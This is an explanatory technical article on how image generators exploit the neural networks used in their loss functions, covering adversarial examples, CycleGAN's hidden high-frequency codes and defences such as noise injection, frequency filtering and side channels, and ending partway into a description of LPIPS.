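# Preventing shortcuts and adversarial exploitation in loss functions built from neural networks

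## How one neural network scores another

A neural network learns by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far its output is from what its designers want. A short formula can compute the loss for some tasks, but no short formula matches what people mean by a good restored photograph or synthetic voice, so designers often use a second neural network to compute it. A loss that passes one network's output through another network is called a composite loss. The network being trained is called the generator, at least when it produces images, sound or text. Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) call the scoring network the loss network in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*.

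Loss networks make errors, and a generator can exploit them to lower its loss without improving its outputs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) described a pair of image translators that hid details of the input photograph in the translated image as a nearly invisible signal. They warned that when a loss is built from neural networks, one network can exploit another's weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network's output changes greatly. They thought two common frameworks should be checked for this problem, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and perceptual losses, which compare two images by the internal activations of a trained network.

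### The usual form of the loss

The simplest way to score an output image is to compare it with a target pixel by pixel. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, gave the standard complaint about this: shift a photograph sideways by one pixel and it looks the same, yet the pixel-by-pixel loss is large. They trained their generators on a weighted sum of several losses, and many composite losses still have that shape:

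$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_{rec}\,\ell_{rec}(g_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_{perc}\,\ell_{perc}(g_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_{adv}\,\ell_{adv}(g_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the target, $g_\theta$ the generator with weights $\theta$, and each $\lambda$ a number that the designer picks. The reconstruction term compares pixels, usually by their absolute or squared difference, and involves no second network. The perceptual term compares activations. Johnson and colleagues ran the output $\hat y$ and the target $y$ through VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, took the $N_j$ activations $\phi_j$ at one layer, and used

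$$\ell_{perc}(\hat y,y)=\frac{1}{N_j}\,\|\phi_j(\hat y)-\phi_j(y)\|_2^2 .$$

The most common perceptual loss is now LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images' features in a neural network, using feature weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. The adversarial term is the score from a discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator to tell real data from generated data.

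Such sums are common in work from 2026. In *CoD-Lite*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) built an image compressor that decodes 1080p pictures at 42 frames per second. They fine-tuned it on an absolute pixel difference, LPIPS, an adversarial term, a term for the codebook where the compressor looks up its image codes, and a distillation term from a larger diffusion model. Three of those five terms run through a second network. Another compressor, *CADC* (2026), adds a distance measured with CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. In super-resolution, which turns a small or degraded photograph into a sharp one, *DriftSR* (2026) combines squared error and LPIPS with a term that shifts the distribution of outputs. *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) combines squared error, LPIPS, score distillation and a GAN loss.

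Diffusion models normally build an image by removing noise over many steps, and they lose fidelity when limited to a few. Adversarial losses restore that fidelity, according to *NitroFusion2* (2026), and *ROAD* (2026) uses purely adversarial training to produce a one-step text-to-image model. Diffusion models that work on raw pixels have also begun to use perceptual loss terms, and *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) cites PixelGen as an example. In reward fine-tuning, the scoring network is a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Developers have also begun to combine reinforcement learning with distillation, as in Flash-DMD, which *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) cites.

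### The gradient that trains and the gradient that attacks

Training changes the weights by gradient descent, in small steps along the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Write $\hat y=g_\theta(x)$ for the generator's output and $s(\hat y)$ for the loss network's score of it, counted so that lower is better. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta\, s(g_\theta(x))=\left(\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat y}\,s(\hat y)$$

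The left factor describes how each pixel would change if each of the generator's weights changed. The right factor is the loss network's gradient with respect to its own input. This gradient holds one number per pixel value and is the loss network's only contribution to the step. It gives the direction in which the score improves fastest, regardless of whether the picture improves.

Someone attacking an image classifier computes the same vector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term adversarial example in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label. To find it, they minimised the size of the change plus the classifier's loss for the wrong label. Apart from the size penalty, this is ordinary training with the pixels adjusted instead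 of the weights. The search succeeded on every network and every sample they tried. They got AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, to classify assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none.

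Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,c)\big)$$

$J(x,c)$ is the classifier's loss for the true label $c$, and the step moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues preferred the iterated version, projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the permitted range of change after each one. They started it from 100,000 random points around the same image and the final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

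Different networks partly share these weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of a dataset, then made adversarial examples for one and tested them on the other. With the perturbations scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second classifier misclassified 43% of the examples, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same strength. A second network used to check a generator's outputs may therefore be fooled by some of the same outputs as the first.

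### Why tiny changes add up

Take the simplest possible loss network, a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let the weights have an average size of 0.01, and move every value by 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit scale, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. On average each value adds 0.01/255 to the score, next to nothing. Together they add

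$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9 .$$

No viewer would notice the difference. If the changes went up or down at random and every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.015, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that changing each of $n$ input values by $\varepsilon$ can shift a weighted sum by up to $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift grows with $n$ even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. They called this "accidental steganography" because a faint signal that aligns with the weights can affect the sum more than much stronger signals that do not.

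The linear account does not fully fit real networks, which are not weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks whose response consists of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the response bent more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The one-step attack still works, so the linear account helps explain why many small changes can be enough to fool a network, but it should not be taken as a description of what happens inside a deep one.

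A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in the input can change the output. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so a function with constant $K$ satisfies $\|f(x+r)-f(x)\|\le K\|r\|$ for every change $r$. In the linear example with equal-sized weights, $K$ is about 3.9 when changes are measured by Euclidean length. The invisible change has a length of about 1.5, and the product is again 5.9, so even a single-digit constant can allow a large change in the output. In a deep network, multiplying the bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers of AlexNet. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers.

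A small bound on a classifier's Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples up to a certain size, though a large bound does not prove that they exist. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this size as the classifier's safety margin at the image divided by the Lipschitz constant. The same textbook reports the criticism that such a bound may restrict a network's abilities too much. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed that classifiers with strong guarantees of this sort exist, and attributed the difficulty to the available methods for computing the constant. Restricting a loss network in this way probably also makes it less useful for training a generator to produce fine texture, because fine texture consists of small changes to many pixels and the network's score would barely respond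 to them.

Adversarial training works on the data instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels, where $\psi$ stands for the weights of the network that needs protection and $\mathcal S$ for the set of permitted changes:

$$\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal S} J(x+\delta,c;\psi)\Big]$$

The inner problem finds the worst change to each training image, and the outer problem adjusts the weights so that the network does well on the changed images. In practice this means attacking every training image and then training on the result. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a digit classifier's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, since random noise seldom points in a harmful direction. Mądry and colleagues found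 that resisting strong attacks requires a considerably larger network. The protection also covers only $\mathcal S$, typically a small neighbourhood around real images, but a generator's outputs can fall anywhere.

### How training differs from an attack

Johnson and colleagues in effect compared two ways of minimising a style-transfer loss, which rewards an image for combining the content of one picture with the style of another. The earlier method adjusted the pixels of each image separately, as an attacker does. They instead trained a generator on the same loss with about 80,000 photographs, then measured the loss on 50 new ones. A single pass through the generator reached about the same loss as 50 to 100 rounds of pixel adjustment. The pixel method took up to 500 rounds to settle.

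The generator learns to fool the loss network to a considerable degree, but less than an attacker can. This is expected, because an attacker can fit a separate pattern to every image, while training has to find one set of weights for all inputs. A trick that fools the loss network on a single image barely lowers the average loss unless the generator can produce a version that works on the others.

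A network's architecture further limits which solutions it can learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location to tell them apart, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture.

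A similar effect may occur in the diffusion models that *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) compares. Some generate pixels directly, and others generate a compressed code that a frozen decoder turns into pixels. Adversarial training restored missing fine detail in the pixel models. In two models with a decoder, the share of fine detail barely changed, from 2.2% to 2.3% in one and from 2.1% to 1.9% in the other. The proposed explanation is that the decoder limits what training can change in the final image. If that is right, the decoder presumably limits fine adversarial patterns too.

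The other terms in the loss also discourage exploitation of the score, but the linear example suggests that their effect is weak. Suppose the output already matches the target, the pixel term has weight 1, and the score has weight $\lambda$. Moving every pixel value by 1/255 raises the mean absolute difference by about 0.0039 and improves the weighted score by $5.9\lambda$, so the change lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.0007. A mean squared difference would rise by only about 0.000015. Because that increase grows with the square of the change, while the score improves in proportion to the change, a small enough change lowers the total loss at any $\lambda$ above zero. Pixel terms therefore limit large, visible departures from the target but do little to prevent faint ones spread over the whole image.

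A cross-hatch pattern in Johnson and colleagues' super-resolution results may be an example of this. The pattern was visible under magnification in images from a generator trained on the feature loss alone, with no pixel term to penalize it. A generator with the same architecture and training data but a pixel loss produced fewer artifacts, so the feature loss was responsible in some way. The experiment does not settle whether the pattern lowered the feature loss or simply had no effect on it.

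A generator has more freedom than an attacker in one respect, because only the attacker has to stay close to a given image. The generator's training also runs for tens of thousands of steps.

### Shortcuts, and a measure of realism

Geirhos and colleagues used the stars and moons example to define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by some of the same researchers, counts adversarial examples as one instance. It also notes that data, architecture, optimiser and objective together usually allow more than one solution. With a composite loss, much of this freedom comes from the objective. A shortcut is then any way of lowering the loss without doing the intended task, and exploitation is a shortcut that relies on the loss network's errors.

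Loss networks also rely on shortcuts. Many were first trained as classifiers, which learn whatever features separate the classes. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard image networks rely far more on texture than on overall shape, so they classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. A generator trained on such a network's activations can come to favour the same features. In Johnson and colleagues' style transfers, people and animals stayed recognisable while the backgrounds warped. One explanation they offered is that VGG-16 has features for people and animals because its training images contained them.

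Finding out whether a lower loss has brought more realistic images takes a separate measure. The usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). The procedure feeds the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, another image classifier, and reads off the activations of the last pooling layer. It then takes the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the generated set, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ of the real set, and treats both sets as Gaussian distributions. The distance between them is

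$$d^2=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. In the original tests, FID rose steadily as the researchers added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to the images. FID describes a whole set, so it cannot show whether a particular output matches its input. It also relies on a neural network, a classifier with much the same training as VGG-16, so it may share some of the loss network's errors. Sample sizes vary (Jia and colleagues used 1,000 images in one of their comparisons), so FID figures from different papers can seldom be compared directly.

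### Frozen, opposed and cooperating loss networks

How far a generator can exploit a loss network depends on whether and how that network changes while the generator trains. Designers often freeze it, as Johnson and colleagues did with VGG-16 and as is usually done with LPIPS. Its errors then stay fixed, so the generator has the whole training run to find them. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that distance between a convolutional network's activations cannot track perceived distance very well if the network can put two images that look identical in different classes.

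A discriminator trains against the generator. When the generator finds a pattern that the discriminator mistakes for real, the discriminator's next updates teach it to treat that pattern as a sign of a fake, so any one error tends not to last. But new errors can appear as old ones are corrected, and at every step the generator follows the gradient of the current discriminator, including its errors. Some distillation methods combine a frozen network with a trained discriminator. *NitroFusion2* describes ADD as training small discriminator heads on top of DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose image encoder. *ROAD* describes LADD as doing the same on top of a frozen diffusion model. The heads can adapt to new exploits, but only to those that are detectable in the frozen features.

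A loss network can also train in cooperation with the generator. Under a cycle-consistency loss, a network $F$ translates an image $x$ into another domain, a second network $G$ translates it back, and both train to minimise $\|G(F(x))-x\|$. Chu and colleagues compare this to an attack on $G$ that searches for an input $y$ that makes $G$ produce a chosen image $x^*$, by minimising $\|G(y)-x^*\|$. The two expressions are nearly the same, with $F$ in the attacker's place, but under the cycle-consistency loss $G$ also changes in ways that help the attack succeed. The researchers found that as training went on, they could make $G$ produce a chosen image with smaller changes to its input.

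## How cycle-consistency losses lead to hidden information

Chu and colleagues found a hidden signal in the translators of CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of picture into another without matched examples. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed it because matched pairs are often expensive or do not exist. For example, CycleGAN can learn from a collection of Monet landscapes and a collection of landscape photographs, even though there are no photographs of the scenes as he painted them.

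CycleGAN has two generators. If the collections are aerial photographs and street maps, $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Each collection also has a discriminator, $D_Y$ for maps and $D_X$ for photographs. The adversarial losses alone do not require a generator's output to match its input. $F$ could turn every photograph into a convincing map of some other town, and as long as the maps looked right as a group, the loss would be as low as for a correct translation. Zhu and colleagues also found the adversarial loss hard to train on by itself, because the generator often learned to give the same output for every input.

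They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss in both directions, by analogy with a sentence that goes from English to French and back and should come out unchanged:

$$\mathcal L_{cyc}=\mathbb E_x\,\|G(F(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb E_y\,\|F(G(y))-y\|_1$$

The total loss is the two adversarial losses plus $\lambda\mathcal L_{cyc}$, and Zhu et al. set $\lambda=10$ in all their experiments. They reasoned that $F$ and $G$ should be inverses of each other, so that photographs and maps correspond one to one. In their examples, some aerial photographs looked almost unchanged after being translated into maps and back. In hindsight, these reconstructions were too good, because a map leaves out much of the detail in a photograph.

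### A photograph holds more than a map

A single map fits a vast number of photographs, which differ in the colour of the roofs or the position of the trees. Take two such photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose that $F$ honestly gives both the same map $y$. $G$ then has one input and can return only one photograph, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|G(y)-x_1\|+\|G(y)-x_2\|\ \ge\ \|x_1-x_2\| .$$

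If $F$ produces the same map for two inputs, the average reconstruction error over the two is at least half the difference between them, however good $G$ is. The error can only be lower if $F$ produces two different maps. $D_Y$ penalises differences that make a map look unreal, but not differences too faint for it to detect.

An image can hold a lot of information in faint differences. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If each value carries one hidden bit, say by being odd or even on the 8-bit scale, the image holds about 24 kilobytes of hidden data. That is three bits per pixel, enough for a decent JPEG of the original photograph, and no value has to change by more than one level. During training, the translators also pass each other unrounded values, which can hold even more.

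### The 2017 experiments

Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN for 500 epochs on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photograph from outside the training set that showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, but the photograph reconstructed from that map had the dots in exactly the right places. Nearly every aerial photograph they tried gave a similar result, as did CycleGANs trained on other datasets. When they applied adaptive histogram equalisation, which raises the contrast within each small neighbourhood of an image, a fine texture appeared in parts of the generated map that had looked empty. They compared this with a real map treated the same way.

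To find out what kind of signal carried the information, they added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V=\mathbb E_{x,z}\,\|G(F(x)+z)-G(F(x))\|_1$$

Averaged over 50 photographs, $V$ was already near its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three levels on the 8-bit scale, which is invisible to a viewer. As the noise was made smoother, so that neighbouring pixels changed together, its effect soon became very small. $G$ therefore responded strongly to fine changes and weakly to coarse ones, including changes to what a person would recognise as the map. Saving the map as a lossy JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. They concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in a faint signal of high spatial frequency.

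The next test was whether pieces of this code add up. The researchers edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map, calling the changes $\Delta'$ and $\Delta''$. They added both changes to the original map, and $G$ returned a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artifacts. That is how $G$ would behave if the changes were small enough for its response to be nearly linear:

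$$G(F(x)+\Delta'+\Delta'')\approx G(F(x))+dG\,\Delta'+dG\,\Delta''$$

Here $dG$ is the derivative of $G$ at the original map. Scaling $\Delta'$ also changed the output roughly in proportion. The code was surprisingly spread out, since adding one tree changed the map far beyond the tree's position, but $G$ still produced the tree after the researchers masked the distant pixels.

Adding $\Delta'$ to the map of an entirely different place did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artifacts, so at least part of the hidden signal works only in combination with the map that contains it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the signal as a full-resolution blueprint of the source image, which seems a little strong given this result.

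The last experiment was the direct attack on $G$, which started from a map $y_0$ unrelated to the target photograph $x^*$. Adding a faint signal to virtually any starting map made $G$ produce the target, and the finished map $y^*$ looked the same as $y_0$. Anyone able to alter the input slightly could therefore choose the output. According to Chu and colleagues, earlier work had found that the same attack on variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, needs noticeable changes to the input.

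### How the second translator comes to cooperate

$G$ trains on the same cycle loss as $F$, so once $F$'s maps contain even a weak trace of the lost detail, $G$ can lower the loss by amplifying it. $D_Y$ penalises any trace strong enough to detect, which keeps the trace faint. Together, these pressures favour a $G$ with very high gain. If two photographs differ by 0.1 in every colour value and their maps differ by only 0.01, $G$ needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 10 to recover both exactly, and a fainter trace requires a larger constant.

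Rising gain would explain why the attack on $G$ needed smaller changes as training went on, but $G$ was also getting better at generating aerial photographs, which may be another cause. Early in training, it may not have been able to produce a convincing photograph from any map. A comparison with a $G$ trained on the adversarial loss alone could separate the two effects, but Chu and colleagues did not run one.

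### Hiding when an honest round trip is possible

Missing information explains why translating between photographs and maps with a low cycle loss requires hiding, but networks can also hide information when the output could show it openly. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) trained a CycleGAN to turn simple masks, in which ellipses mark the positions of cell nuclei, into microscope images. A microscope image can show where the nuclei are, so the round trip from mask to image to mask was possible without hiding anything. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the second translator recovered the full mask almost perfectly.

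Utz and colleagues suggest this happens because a microscope image with missing nuclei looks about as realistic as one with all of them. The discriminator then barely penalizes the first translator for omitting nuclei, and a hidden code satisfies the cycle loss as well as drawing them would.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, reported hidden information even in translation between two computer-rendered actors who performed the same actions against the same background. Their indirect evidence was that reconstructions were several times more sensitive to noise with an ordinary CycleGAN than with one trained to resist it. Hiding information may be easier to learn than the intended translation, so giving the two domains equal amounts of information might not prevent it.

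### Noise between the translators

The most direct remedy is to damage the code before it reaches $G$. Bashkirova and colleagues added Gaussian noise $z$ to the translated image during training and kept the rest of the cycle loss as it was:

$$\mathcal L_{noisy}=\mathbb E_{x,z}\,\|G(F(x)+z)-x\|_1$$

They chose the lowest noise level at which the reconstruction lost the details that the translation should remove, such as road texture. For maps and video game frames, this level was 0.06, or about 8 of the 256 intensity levels. Noise also hinders the cooperation described above, because a $G$ that amplifies faint signals also amplifies the noise.

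Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces capacity. A signal of standard deviation $S$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $N$ can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+S^2/N^2)$ bits per value. With a signal of one level and noise of eight, that is 0.011 bits. The 256 by 256 image, which had room for 24 kilobytes, now has room for about 275 bytes. Noise of this strength therefore removes most of the hidden code, but $F$ can still hide some information. To restore one bit per value, $F$ would have to raise the signal to about 14 levels, which the discriminator is much more likely to detect.

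Bashkirova and colleagues tested for hidden codes in label maps, images in which each colour stands for a type of object. They replaced every pixel of the translated label map with the nearest colour from the palette, which removes faint signals, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On the game frames, the difference was 27.4 for the ordinary CycleGAN and 9.2 for the one with noise. On Google maps, it fell from 21.8 to 12.3 with noise.

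Chu and colleagues had hoped that a model unable to hide information would learn more meaningful translations, but average accuracy per class on the game frames rose only from 22.6% to 24.0%, while a model trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. The noise run on game frames also used lower weights for the cycle loss, so the change may not be due to the noise alone. A small gap also does not prove that a model translates well. UNIT, another translation system, had a gap of only 6.4 but an accuracy of 7.5%. Its gap may have been small because its reconstructions were poor with or without the palette.

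Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, found a larger benefit from noise. They trained one translator to label street scenes, using correct labels, and the other to rebuild the scene from the labels. They tried both Gaussian noise and rounding, which restricts each value to a fixed number of levels. With noise injection, mean intersection over union (the standard overlap score for labelling) was 5.7 percentage points higher than for the same CycleGAN without noise and 4.9 points higher than for a labelling network with no cycle. The cycle without noise was therefore slightly worse than no cycle.

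### A discriminator for the reconstruction

Bashkirova and colleagues' second defence is a "guess" discriminator. It receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the reconstruction, while the translators are trained to make it fail. An ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a generated image with the same content, and the researchers expected this comparison to make hidden codes easier to detect. With this defence, the gap fell from 27.4 to 11.4 on the game frames and from 21.8 to 7.5 on the maps, but the model still hid road markings.

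The loss alone doesn't clearly explain why this should prevent hiding. The guess discriminator doesn't receive the map, which contains the code, and it couldn't distinguish a perfect reconstruction made from that code from the original. Part of the effect may come from the cycle weights, which were 10 in the ordinary CycleGAN and between 1 and 2 in every guess run. A low weight reduces the benefit of a pixel-perfect reconstruction. However, Bashkirova and colleagues say that lowering the weights without either defence gave unreliable translations on the game frames. Zhu and colleagues had earlier tried replacing the pixel comparison in the cycle loss with an adversarial one and saw no improvement.

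### Denoisers and frequency filters

Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put an image denoiser between the two translators to remove faint, high-frequency signals. They were turning daytime driving scenes into night scenes to train a labelling network, and their method produced better training data than a standard CycleGAN. The denoiser is a neural network that stays frozen during training. The cycle loss's gradient still flows back through it to $F$, so $F$ can in principle learn a code that the denoiser fails to remove.

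Utz and colleagues used a fixed filter instead. They took the discrete cosine transform of the translated image, which splits it into spatial frequencies as JPEG does, and set the highest 50% of the frequencies to zero. They filtered images only for the cycle loss, so the discriminators still received the full output. To compare the filter with a denoiser and with Gaussian noise, they used each version to generate training images for a network that outlines nuclei, then tested that network on real microscope images. The table gives each network's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of nuclei it found. A detection needs an overlap of 0.5 with the true outline to count as a loose match and 0.75 to count as a strict one.

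| CycleGAN version | Varied cells, loose | Varied cells, strict | Uniform cells, loose | Uniform cells, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.6% | 43.3% | 92.1% | 77.3% |
| Frequency filter | 74.0% | 67.4% | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Denoising network | 74.7% | 62.4% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3% | 44.5% | 79.1% | 61.1% |

Each score is an average of three runs. The scores for Gaussian noise had standard deviations between 28 and 52 points, so its ranking is unreliable. The researchers think noise made training less stable. After inspecting the images, they concluded that the denoiser had reduced hiding but not eliminated it, since some nuclei in the recovered masks were still missing from the images. They saw no hiding with the filter, and judged that noise had removed it too.

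With either remedy, the nuclei generated by the first translator still differed from those in the original mask, and they differed most with noise. But the generated image and the mask recovered from it agreed better, so Utz and colleagues trained their outlining network on recovered masks. The filter blocks the frequencies where CycleGAN tends to encode the hidden information, but in theory a translator could learn to use the lower half of the frequencies instead.

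### An open channel for the missing detail

A designer can also provide an explicit place to store the information instead of damaging the code. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, next to red, green and blue, to store whatever the visible map cannot show. $G$ would then depend less on amplifying faint signals.

Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented CycleGAN*, built a version of this idea with latent codes, which are short lists of numbers. In the notation used here, a photograph goes through the cycle like this:

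$$\hat y=F(x,z_y),\qquad \hat z_x=E(x,\hat y),\qquad x'=G(\hat y,\hat z_x)$$

The random code $z_y$ supplies details that a map has and a photograph lacks. A third network, $E$, takes the photograph and its map and encodes the details missing from the map as $\hat z_x$, which $G$ uses to rebuild the photograph. An extra discriminator keeps these codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. Almahairi and colleagues explain that simply feeding random codes to both translators and keeping the usual cycle loss fails, because that loss trains the translators to ignore the codes.

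The open channel removes one incentive to hide information in the image, but the loss does not prohibit it. If $\hat z_x$ is too small to hold all the missing detail, $F$ can still reduce the cycle-consistency loss by hiding the rest in the image.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines an open channel with noise. Some maps contain place names, which an aerial photograph cannot show. When an ordinary CycleGAN turns such a map into a photograph and back, it hides the names in the photograph. In StegoGAN, a small network marks the features inside $G$ that have no counterpart in a photograph. $G$ generates the photograph from only the other features. The marked features go directly to $F$, and noise added to the photograph disrupts any hidden code that remains.

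The side channel has to be limited, so the loss includes a penalty that keeps the number of marked features small. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty in a test on Google maps, FID worsened from 77.3 to 271.1. Their explanation is that without it the network can send everything through the side channel, so the translators no longer have to learn the translation. On French maps, the full system got 74.8% of pixels approximately right, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN.

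### Dropping the round trip

Only removing the demand for an exact reconstruction removes the incentive to hide information. Wu and colleagues mention the option of dropping the half of the cycle loss that rebuilds the richer domain from the poorer one, such as photographs from maps. This would not have helped with the nuclei, where information was hidden during the cycle from mask to image and back to mask.

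Another option is CUT, from *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020), which replaces the cycle with a contrastive loss. Three of CycleGAN's designers worked on it. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, use a similar loss in their own translator. It takes the features $\hat v$ at one position in the output, the features $v^+$ at the same position in the input, and features $v^-_n$ from $N$ other positions:

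$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{\exp(\hat v\cdot v^+/\tau)}{\exp(\hat v\cdot v^+/\tau)+\sum_{n=1}^N\exp(\hat v\cdot v^-_n/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when each part of the output resembles the matching part of the input more than it resembles the others. No second translator has to recover the roof tiles, so the output has no need for a detailed hidden code. A small code might still lower the loss, since the translator's own encoder computes the features and trains along with it. But that code would need only 8 bits to identify one position out of 256, far fewer than it would need to reconstruct the content at that position.

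### Tumours and traffic lights that were never there

Translators can also invent features without hiding any information. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed that translated brain scans could gain or lose tumours depending on how common tumours were in the target collection. The adversarial loss rewards outputs that, as a group, resemble that collection. If 60% of the target scans contain tumours and none of the source scans do, a faithful translator produces no tumours, and the discriminator can use their absence to help tell its outputs from real target scans. Drawing tumours into healthy scans lowers the translator's loss because it removes this difference.

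Wu and colleagues tested this case on two types of MRI scan. All 800 source scans in training were healthy, 60% of the target scans had tumours, and every scan in the test set was healthy. A separate tumour detector flagged about 22 of every 10,000 pixels in CycleGAN's output, 17 in CUT's and 1.1 in StegoGAN's. Removing the round trip, as CUT does, therefore helped only a little, and a code meant for a second translator cannot explain the tumours in CUT's output. A cycle loss should discourage invented tumours, because the second translator has to remove them, but a hidden copy of the original in the image makes that easy.

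Li and colleagues studied the same failure in driving scenes. Discriminators learn that lights are typical of night images, so translators add headlights and traffic signals that the daytime scene did not contain. Their discriminator has a second output that labels objects pixel by pixel, and the loss penalizes the translator when an object appears where the annotations have none. They also push the features of invented objects away from those of real ones. Object detection after day-to-night translation improved by 15.5% overall and by 31.7% for classes such as traffic lights.

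These tests measured invented objects, not hidden codes. Some diffusion models also use cycle-consistency losses, as Wu and colleagues point out, so the incentive to hide information is not limited to GANs. There seems to be no published test for hidden codes in translation models from 2025 or 2026.

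## Where perceptual losses are blind or oversensitive

The network behind a perceptual loss is normally frozen, unlike CycleGAN's translators, so researchers can look for its errors in advance. Most of that work concerns LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

### How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS runs two images, $x$ and $x_0$, through the same image classifier, usually AlexNet, VGG-16 or the smaller SqueezeNet, and records the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer there is one activation per channel, a channel being the output of one filter. LPIPS divides this list of activations by its length, which turns it into a vector of length 1. It subtracts the vector for one image from the vector for the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and adds up the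 squares. Finally it averages over all positions in the layer and sums over the layers:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat y^l_{hw}$ and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ are the normalised activations of the two images at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel.

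The weights $w_l$ come from human choices. Online workers saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted versions and picked the one closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues froze the classifier and fitted only the channel weights (1,472 in the VGG version). They reset negative weights to zero so that a larger difference in a feature would never make two images count as more alike.

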